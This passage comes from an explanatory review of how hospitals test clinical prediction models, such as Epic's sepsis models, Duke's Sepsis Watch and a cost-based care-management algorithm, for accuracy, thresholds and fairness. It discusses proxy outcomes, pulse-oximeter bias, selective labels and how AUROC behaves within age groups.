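Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US government health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The drop to 0.63 therefore does not isolate the effect of moving the model to new patients.

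Epic responded to the criticism by announcing that it would fine-tune the model to each hospital's patients. Youssef and colleagues interpret this as an implicit move away from the idea that one model suits every hospital.

Later studies of the first version support that move. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's results at nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. At the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. But a hospital could not have worked out its own result from its sepsis rate, because one with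 a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and one with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60.

A local test can also mislead if it counts the wrong predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan in three ways.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
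| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians were counted as suspecting sepsis once they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its apparent accuracy came from detecting what clinicians already suspected. Before they suspected sepsis, it ranked patients no better than chance. A hospital that counted every prediction would have reported an excellent AUROC, even though the model added little to what its doctors already knew.

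*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in Houston. Across 145,885 visits, the model flagged only 14.7% of patients who developed sepsis within the six-hour window. Half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Most of the patients were Hispanic (59%) or Black (26%), and Ostermayer and colleagues believe this difference from the training population probably contributed to the poor result. Their evidence is weak because they report how often sepsis occurred in each group but not how well the model performed in each. Differences in care or in the definition of sepsis could also explain the result.

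### How a hospital runs a local test

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. This version adds up the results of many small decision trees (a gradient-boosted tree model), and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, before the network considered using it.

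From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes. The records system stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians. Hiding the scores matters because an alert can lead staff to treat a patient, and treatment can change the outcome being predicted. The test covered 198,494 visits, of which 2.9% involved sepsis by the definition used to train the model.

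The length of a silent run depends on how many cases the hospital must collect. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, if patients without it outnumber them. At a sepsis rate of 3%, a hospital needs about 3,300 visits to collect 100 cases. It needs about 67,000 visits to collect 100 cases in a subgroup that makes up 5% of its patients.

The hospital must match each predictor to the right field in its own records. If a laboratory test is stored under an unexpected name, it may never reach the model, which may go on producing scores without it. Staff at Mass General Brigham matched a sepsis model's inputs to local equivalents and decided how to handle missing data, such as by assuming a patient was breathing room air if nobody had recorded how the patient was receiving oxygen. They also reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to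 check that their data queries and sepsis labels were correct. Testers can also run statistical tests for shift, which compare local inputs with the training data.

The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men. It was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients. It varied more by route into hospital, and was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, most of whom are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis.

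AUROC does not show which patients a hospital would miss at its threshold. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe those patients at three Boston-area hospitals. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, at a threshold score of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
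|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Sepsis cases | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 0.8% | 8.9% | 32.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Someone who wants equal error rates would reject this model because it missed 35 of the 54 young patients with sepsis, but someone who judges by net benefit might accept it. If staff are willing to check any patient with at least a 10% risk of sepsis, the model has a higher net benefit than flagging everybody or nobody in all three age groups, since sepsis occurred in more than 10% of flagged patients and in less than 4% of the others. If staff would check only patients with a risk of at least 15%, using the model for patients over 69 is worse than flagging none of them. The sensitivity for the youngest group is also imprecise because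 it is based on only 54 cases (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 49%).

Differences by sex and race were smaller. Sensitivity was 65% for men and 59% for women, and it ranged from 57% to 63% across racial groups. The false-positive rate was 15% for White patients and 6% for Black patients.

Tuttle and colleagues also show that the result depends on how testers count repeated predictions. The figures above use one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest in the whole stay for patients without sepsis. The overall AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. They then repeated the test hour by hour, comparing recent scores with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert,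 as many hospitals do, the AUROC was 0.53. Hospitals should therefore test alerts as their staff will receive them.

**Choosing a local threshold.** Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold using a statistical rule that balances sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The rule selected a score of 9, at which the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits. Staff would have to check about nine patients for each true case. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the rule selected a score of 18, and the model still flagged 36% of them. As with the rules in the X-ray studies, a hospital would still have to weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment and how many alerts its nurses can answer.

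Fine-tuning goes further than recalibration because it changes the model's parameters. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023, before the silent run. Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning after the silent run, using the data from that run. The hospital would then need data from new patients to test the revised model fairly, because it would have already used the earlier patients' data for training.

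Local training did not solve every problem. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. The model had a positive net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where the calculation gives false alarms little weight.

After testing a model, a hospital can accept it, reject it, or use it only where it works. When Dutta and colleagues counted each prediction separately, with an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that the model may work best in the early stages of care. They also caution that good performance in a silent run does not prove that patients will benefit, since this depends on how clinicians respond to the alerts.

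### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2. It covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

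To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model reached a sensitivity of 60% at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
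| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy on the test that version 1 had failed, which counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Its AUROCs on that test ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity differed widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases in the test. This difference was expected, because fine-tuning in effect gave each site a different model, but it means one hospital cannot use another's threshold.

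The results are less impressive in the last row of the table, which counts patients excluded from the main analysis as missed cases. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. With these patients included, the model caught 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and between 48% and 54% at the other sites. The share excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital can run a blood test, so it can differ between hospitals even when their patients' disease is similar.

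Wong and colleagues also audited the model for fairness, calculating the sepsis rate, the typical range of scores and the AUROC for groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed the sepsis rate. They found no major departures from this pattern to suggest that age, sex, race or ethnicity alone made performance better or worse.

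This result is reassuring but limited. The audit did not compare sensitivity or false-positive rates, so it does not show whether the model misses more sepsis in some groups than in others. It also treats a gap that follows the sepsis rate as acceptable without explaining it, although a higher sepsis rate does not in itself lower AUROC. Dutta and colleagues explain their own data by suggesting that where most patients are seriously ill, many have abnormal vital signs, which makes it harder to pick out those about to develop sepsis. Researchers would have to compare equally ill patients to test whether this accounts for the gaps between groups. Some groups were also so small that the audit could have missed a substantial difference. Each site had between 30 and 68 Asian patients with sepsis, and Michigan had 45 Hispanic patients with sepsis.

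### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, is the main example of a sepsis model that kept its accuracy elsewhere without retraining. Duke built it on hospital records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio.

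An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives more detail on each site. Two of the departments belong to hospitals and two stand alone.

| | Akron City | Barberton | Green (standalone) | Wadsworth (standalone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 121,131 | 48,244 | 22,893 | 12,737 |
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
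| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 24% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if 20% of alerts are correct | 76% | 71% | 27% | 61% |

The model ranked patients best at Green, but its alerts would be least useful there because sepsis was rare. If every department required one alert in five to be correct, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at Akron City but only 27% at Green. Even a model that performs well across hospitals therefore needs an alert threshold set for each one. Valan and colleagues recommend setting it after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

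They also report similar performance for Black and White patients at each site. At Akron City, the AUROC was 0.911 for Black patients and 0.918 for White patients. This is good evidence of similar performance there, because Black patients made 36,431 visits. At Wadsworth, the AUROC for Black patients was 0.974, but they made only 279 visits. If they had sepsis as often as other patients there, this figure is based on about five cases.

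The AUROCs alone make the contrast with Epic's first model look clearer than it is. Sepsis Watch's developers took part in the Ohio test, which used past records and covered everyone who came to an emergency department. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on hospital inpatients, who are harder to rank by risk. The choice of patients can change the AUROC a lot. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

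### The case for pooled testing

Instead of each hospital running its own test, researchers can test centrally by combining or comparing results from many hospitals and publishing them for all to use. The clearest advantage of central testing is a larger sample. Green and Wadsworth each recorded about 240 sepsis cases in two years, which is enough to test the model on their patients as a whole but far too few to test it by age, sex and ethnicity. *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* drew on data from 461 US hospitals, and a dataset of that kind can include many more patients from small groups.

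Central testing also saves work. Valan and colleagues note that local fine-tuning needs additional expertise, staff and computing equipment, which a small hospital may not have. Central testing makes results comparable as well. On Michigan's records, the first Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47 depending on which predictions the researchers counted, so hospitals that each chose their own method could not learn much from one another. In the study of version 2, all four health systems used the same definition of sepsis and the same analysis, and shared results without sharing patient records. Comparing hospitals can also suggest why a model fails. The nine-hospital study linked poor performance to sicker patients, which one hospital's data could not have shown.

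The main objection is that a model's average performance across many hospitals may not match its performance at any of them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for each death the model predicted. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group of patients would probably fall, was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see anywhere from just under a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

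A hospital can use this interval, when a pooled study reports it, to decide how much local testing it needs. A check of the inputs, calibration and alert numbers may be enough if the interval is narrow, but a wide interval calls for a full silent run. Van Calster and colleagues add that even good results at tens of sites would not guarantee good performance at the next one. The Epic and Duke results support having many hospitals test small subgroups together, while each sets its own threshold and confirms that its data reach the model correctly.

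Repeating the local test, as Youssef and colleagues propose, is harder once staff can see the alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that alerts may prompt treatment for patients who would never have developed sepsis, and that anyone retraining the model must account for this. The four-site study of version 2 had a related problem. Its definition of sepsis depends partly on whether clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these orders can make its own prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care, so they compared sepsis rates before and after the change of model instead. They found no significant difference. This makes a large distortion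 less likely, although the rate could also stay the same if alerts added some sepsis labels while early treatment prevented other cases.

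## Whether the recorded outcome can be trusted

When a hospital tests a model on its own patients, it calculates sensitivity, calibration and net benefit by comparing each prediction with the outcome in the patient's record. If the records are less accurate for one group, these measures show how well the model predicts the records rather than the patients' health.

Records can mislead when the developer chose a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. They can also mislead when an instrument works less well on some patients, or when doctors never tested some patients.

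### Cost in place of health need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to choose which patients to enrol. Health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

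*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

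The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier research that the difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

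The explanation is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs averaged $1,801 a year less. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible barriers to care, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. Whatever the barrier, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate Black patients' need.

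The team estimated the effect on selection by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Which tests the model would have passed

The study shows that the model was close to calibrated by group when cost was the outcome. A swap test would have found no effect of race, because race was not a predictor. In a comparison of selection rates, the model would even have seemed to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those in the top 3% of scores.

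The reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues would probably not have revealed a problem either. Testers who controlled for predicted cost would have found that patients with the same prediction had roughly the same actual cost, whatever their race. A local test against cost would also have revealed no problem, since the calibration figures came from a hospital that used the model.

Obermeyer and colleagues do not report sensitivity or false-positive rates, so it is unclear whether the model would have satisfied equalised odds for high cost. Black patients had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), so even an accurate model might have had a higher sensitivity for them, and that gap could have wrongly suggested that the model favoured them. Net benefit would have counted every high-cost patient selected as a success, however ill that patient was.

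The problem appeared when the researchers repeated the calibration test with illness as the outcome.

### Changing the outcome

The team then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model scored in the top 3%, in records the team had kept out of training.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
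|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients with high costs and many illnesses, but the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first and the last.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen at each score level.

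The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same predictors and training process but predicted an index of health and cost instead of cost alone. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused most of the bias, but the study did not test whether selecting patients this way improved anyone's health.

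Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. If this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap is larger than the study found.

### When the instrument is biased

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. A laboratory can measure saturation directly in blood drawn from an artery. The oximeter sometimes gives a reassuring reading when the true level is dangerously low, which doctors call hidden or occult hypoxemia.

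Pulse oximeters miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. In paired measurements from the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients' measurements (88 of 749) and 3.6% of White patients' (99 of 2,778). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%, respectively.

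The gap extends beyond the sickest adults. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found it on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, and *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden hypoxemia in 9.6% of Black children's measurements and 5.8% of White children's. All of these figures come from patients whose doctors had drawn arterial blood, so the rates may differ in other patients. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found that patients with hidden hypoxemia fare worse than those without it, but found too little evidence on racial differences in its clinical effects for firm conclusions.

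An error like this can enter a model's inputs, the recorded outcome, or both. Suppose two groups each include 100 patients with low oxygen, and the hospital records a case only if the oximeter detects it. A model that uses the same readings flags 80% of the recorded cases and none of the unrecorded ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low oxygen | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in the records | 90 | 70 |
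| Cases the model flags | 72 | 56 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 72% | 56% |

The test shows equal sensitivity for both groups, although the model misses 28 patients in group A and 44 in group B. If the hospital confirmed every case with an arterial blood test, only the inputs would be biased, and the same test of the model would show the difference.

If only the recorded outcome is biased, a fair model can look unfair because some of its correct flags count as false positives, as in the dispute over X-ray labels. A model that flagged 80% of the true cases in each group, whether or not the oximeter detected them, would appear to have 8 extra false positives in group A and 24 in group B. The hospital might conclude that the model overestimates risk in group B and recalibrate it, which would make it miss more of that group's cases.

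In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) measured how a biased outcome affects software that outlines breast tumours in MRI scans. They trained a model on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and scored its outlines from 0 to 1 by their overlap with reference outlines. When the reference outlines came from expert radiologists, the average score was 0.040 lower for the youngest group than for the oldest. When they came from another automated system, the gap was 0.056, which overstates the true gap by 40%.

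Training on the automated outlines did more damage, widening the gap to 0.066 even when the team scored the results against the experts' outlines. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found a similar effect in experiments that deliberately relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. The relabelling affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

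### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Some outcomes, called selective labels, enter the records only if a doctor orders a test. Developers often assume that untested patients do not have the condition. Chang (2022) warns in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this makes the records less accurate for a group whose members get fewer tests at the same level of risk.

Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 80 of 100 infected patients in one group and 60 of 100 in another, and every culture is positive. The records then contain 80 infections in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that fits these records will underestimate risk more in the second group, but it will appear accurate in a calibration test against the same records. Leaving out untested patients avoids recording missed infections as negatives, but the test then covers only patients a doctor had some reason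 to think were infected.

A hospital considering a model from elsewhere may face this problem together with covariate shift, a difference in patient characteristics. *Beyond the Training Distribution* offers a way to estimate a model's average error at a second hospital that has patient characteristics but no outcomes, using outcomes from tested patients at the first. It rests on four assumptions:

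- At the first hospital, tested and untested patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk.
- Patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the second hospital than at the first.

Under these assumptions,

error at the second hospital = E₁[ *p*₂(*X*)/*p*₁(*X*) × *D*/π(*X*) × *L* ].

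E₁ is the average over the first hospital's patients, and *L* is the error of a prediction. The ratio *p*₂(*X*)/*p*₁(*X*) is how common patients with characteristics *X* are at the second hospital relative to the first. *D* is 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, and π(*X*) is the probability that a patient with characteristics *X* gets the test. If patients of some kind are twice as common at the second hospital, and doctors at the first tested a quarter of them, each tested patient of that kind counts 2 × 4 = 8 times.

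Large weights make the estimate unstable, so the method also predicts the expected error for each kind of patient, averages it over the second hospital's patients, and corrects that average using the weighted errors of tested patients. Moderate mistakes in the weights and the error predictions then bias the estimate less, because the remaining bias depends on the products of those mistakes.

The researchers tested the method on US intensive-care records, using a model trained at one hospital and applied to three target hospitals whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, and they gave older patients a higher risk and a lower chance of having a recorded outcome. The combined method had the least bias at all three targets, and its typical error was among the lowest. At two of them, however, a method that corrected for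 only one of the problems had about the same typical error, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank.

They then used four real outcomes, three blood markers and low oxygen, each known only if a doctor had ordered the test. Ignoring the differences between hospitals gave significantly lower estimates of error for low oxygen at one hospital and for a marker of heart strain at two. Nobody knows the untested patients' results, so this experiment cannot show which estimate was right.

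The first two assumptions are the weakest because nobody can check them from these data. Doctors order a test when they suspect a condition, and their suspicion may rest on signs that aren't recorded, such as how ill a patient looks. The researchers simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and the outcome. Every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger, but the combined method was among the best when the effect was mild or moderate. The experiments estimated error for all of a hospital's patients together. The researchers suggest applying the method to subgroups, which would require enough tested patients in each.

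### Checks a hospital can run

The care-management study shows the value of repeating an audit against a second outcome. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in more detail in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using a public synthetic version of the study's data. They converted the model's scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions and grouped patients by the features that best predict illness. Overall, the predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, very close to the actual 1.36. But they were 0.78 too low in the one-third of records with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high in the healthier groups.

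The model underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records were in the underestimated third, compared with 33% of White patients' records, but the gap within that third was still 0.61. With a model trained on illness, the overall gap was 0.13. A model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which checking race alone would not have shown. The data are synthetic, so these figures may not match those for the original patients.

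The second outcome should have different sources of error from the first. Cost and diagnoses both depend on access to care, so an audit that uses both could find no gap and still miss unmet need. Adding laboratory values or deaths would help. If two audits give different results, at least one of the outcomes is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about, and staff need to find out which.

Clinicians can also review a sample of records without seeing the model's predictions. The sample should include patients recorded as free of the outcome, because any missed cases will be among them. Even with 300 such patients reviewed in each group, a difference between 9 missed cases in one group and 18 in the other could be due to chance. Reviewers also cannot recover the result of a test that nobody ordered.

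The remaining question is whether doctors test the groups equally. *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) shows how to check this. The study matched emergency department visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage urgency, giving 94,320 matched visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. In Boston, 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients had a complete blood count after matching, a gap of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 9.1 before matching.

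White patients in Boston also remained more likely to have a blood culture (10.3%, versus 9.5% of Black patients). If infections were equally common in both groups and each culture were equally likely to find one, the records would contain about 8% fewer infections for Black patients. However, Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3%, versus 17.2% of White patients). Results in Michigan were similar.

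A gap in testing rates between groups suggests that a model may be biased, but it doesn't show by how much. Chang and colleagues could not determine why doctors ordered the tests, and they note that nobody can measure the gap's effect on a model's performance without the true diagnoses. Equal testing rates would not rule out bias either if one group were sicker and needed more tests.

### What would settle the question

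Testing a random sample of patients in each group, whether or not a doctor suspected the condition, would give the most direct evidence on missed cases. With random selection, the hospital does not have to assume that the records contain every reason for ordering a test. To measure an instrument's bias, the hospital would compare it with a more accurate one in the same patients. Both checks are easier when they require a cheap blood test than when they require arterial blood, which is painful to draw.

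Testing a proxy outcome requires a different study. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from care management. A trial could select some patients by predicted cost and others by predicted illness, then compare how much the programme improved their health.

Statistical methods have limited power to detect biased labels without an independent measurement of the outcome. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a method that looks for suspicious disagreements between a model's output and the recorded labels. The method can detect moderate bias without true labels, but it becomes less sensitive when the model has learned the labels' systematic error, because the model's output then agrees with the labels.

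Even perfect measurements would not settle which outcome a model should predict. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lung cancer screening. Some models predict who will develop the disease, while another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from a scan. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. A model that predicts years gained could therefore give a Black patient lower priority than a White patient with the same cancer risk. Choosing between the two outcomes means deciding whether a shorter life expectancy should count against a patient.

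## When a difference by age or sex is a fault

Disease differs by age and sex. Heart disease and most cancers are more common in older people, and a blood result that is normal for a man may indicate illness in a woman. Even an accurate model will therefore perform differently across ages and between the sexes, and supporters of the four views disagree about which differences a hospital should accept. Those who favor equal error rates object whenever a model misses more disease in one group, as the chest X-ray models did in patients under 20, but supporters of the other views accept some of these gaps.

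Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the model is not at fault. In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (2024), Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues simulated 2 million patients in two groups with outcome prevalences of 7% and 13%. They used the formula that generated the outcomes as the prediction model, so its predicted risks were correct for everyone. AUROC was 0.68 in both groups. At a risk threshold of 10%, however, sensitivity was 42% in the low-prevalence group and 78% in the other, and the false-positive rates were 19% and 54%.

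Ladin and colleagues recommend comparing AUROC and calibration between racial groups, because neither measure depends on prevalence. AUROC has a separate problem when the groups are defined by age.

### Why AUROC falls within an age band

AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. When testers pool all ages, the patient with the outcome is the older one in many pairs, and age alone is enough to rank those pairs correctly. These easy pairs disappear within a narrow age band.

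The running example has 250 patients with the outcome and 1,750 without, which makes 437,500 pairs. The table compares an invented better model with a crude one that uses only the two age groups.

| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Pairs | Ranked correctly by age group alone | Ranked correctly by a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | Under 65 | 190,000 | 100% | 95% |
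| Same age group | Same age group | 207,500 | 50% (ties) | 75% |
| Under 65 | 65 and over | 40,000 | 0% | 35% |
| All pairs | | 437,500 | 67% | 80% |

The crude model has an AUROC of 0.67 overall, although it gives every patient in the same age group the same predicted risk. The better model has an AUROC of 0.75 in each age group and 0.80 overall. A tester who compared each group's AUROC with the overall figure might conclude that the better model performs poorly for both young and old patients.

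The effect is large in real data. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* tested models that detect bowel cancer from trends in blood counts. Their c-statistic, which is the AUROC or its equivalent for time-to-event outcomes, ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 within age groups. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 when the researchers grouped patients by the time between their blood tests, so that each group mixed ages.

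The spread of ages also affects the c-statistic. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a study of a heart-disease model in which the c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. A meta-analysis, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, found a similar pattern and reported lower c-statistics in studies with older participants.

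Low c-statistics in old age have causes besides the loss of easy pairs. *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease* followed 55,802 US nurses whom the tool had sorted into categories of relative risk. Adding age to the model raised the overall c-statistic from 0.62 to 0.71. Even without age, the c-statistic fell from 0.71 in women aged 55 and under to 0.59 in those over 70. The tool's risk factors seem to separate older women less well, perhaps because more of them have the same risk factors.

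Testers can check whether a narrow spread of risks accounts for a low AUROC. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a measure of the AUROC that a model would have if its predicted risks were correct. Suppose half of a group have a predicted risk of 2% and half 30%. The expected AUROC is 0.76. In a second group, split evenly between risks of 10% and 30%, it is 0.66. If the actual AUROC in the second group is also 0.66, the narrower spread explains why it is lower than in the first. If it is 0.58, the model ranks these patients worse than its predictions imply.

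Like reweighting, this check can't detect a missing predictor, because leaving one out also brings the predictions closer together and lowers the expected AUROC.

### Treating age as a continuous quantity

Results for patients "aged 60 and over" combine 60-year-olds with 95-year-olds, and moving the boundary can change the gap between age groups. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) avoids age bands by fitting two logistic regressions of the model's flags on age, one in patients with the condition to measure how sensitivity changes with age, and one in patients without it to measure how the false-positive rate changes. If the coefficient of age is *s* per year, the odds of a flag are multiplied by e^(*s*Δ*a*) over an age difference of Δ*a* years. With a coefficient of 0.02, a patient 30 years older has 1.8 times the odds of a flag.

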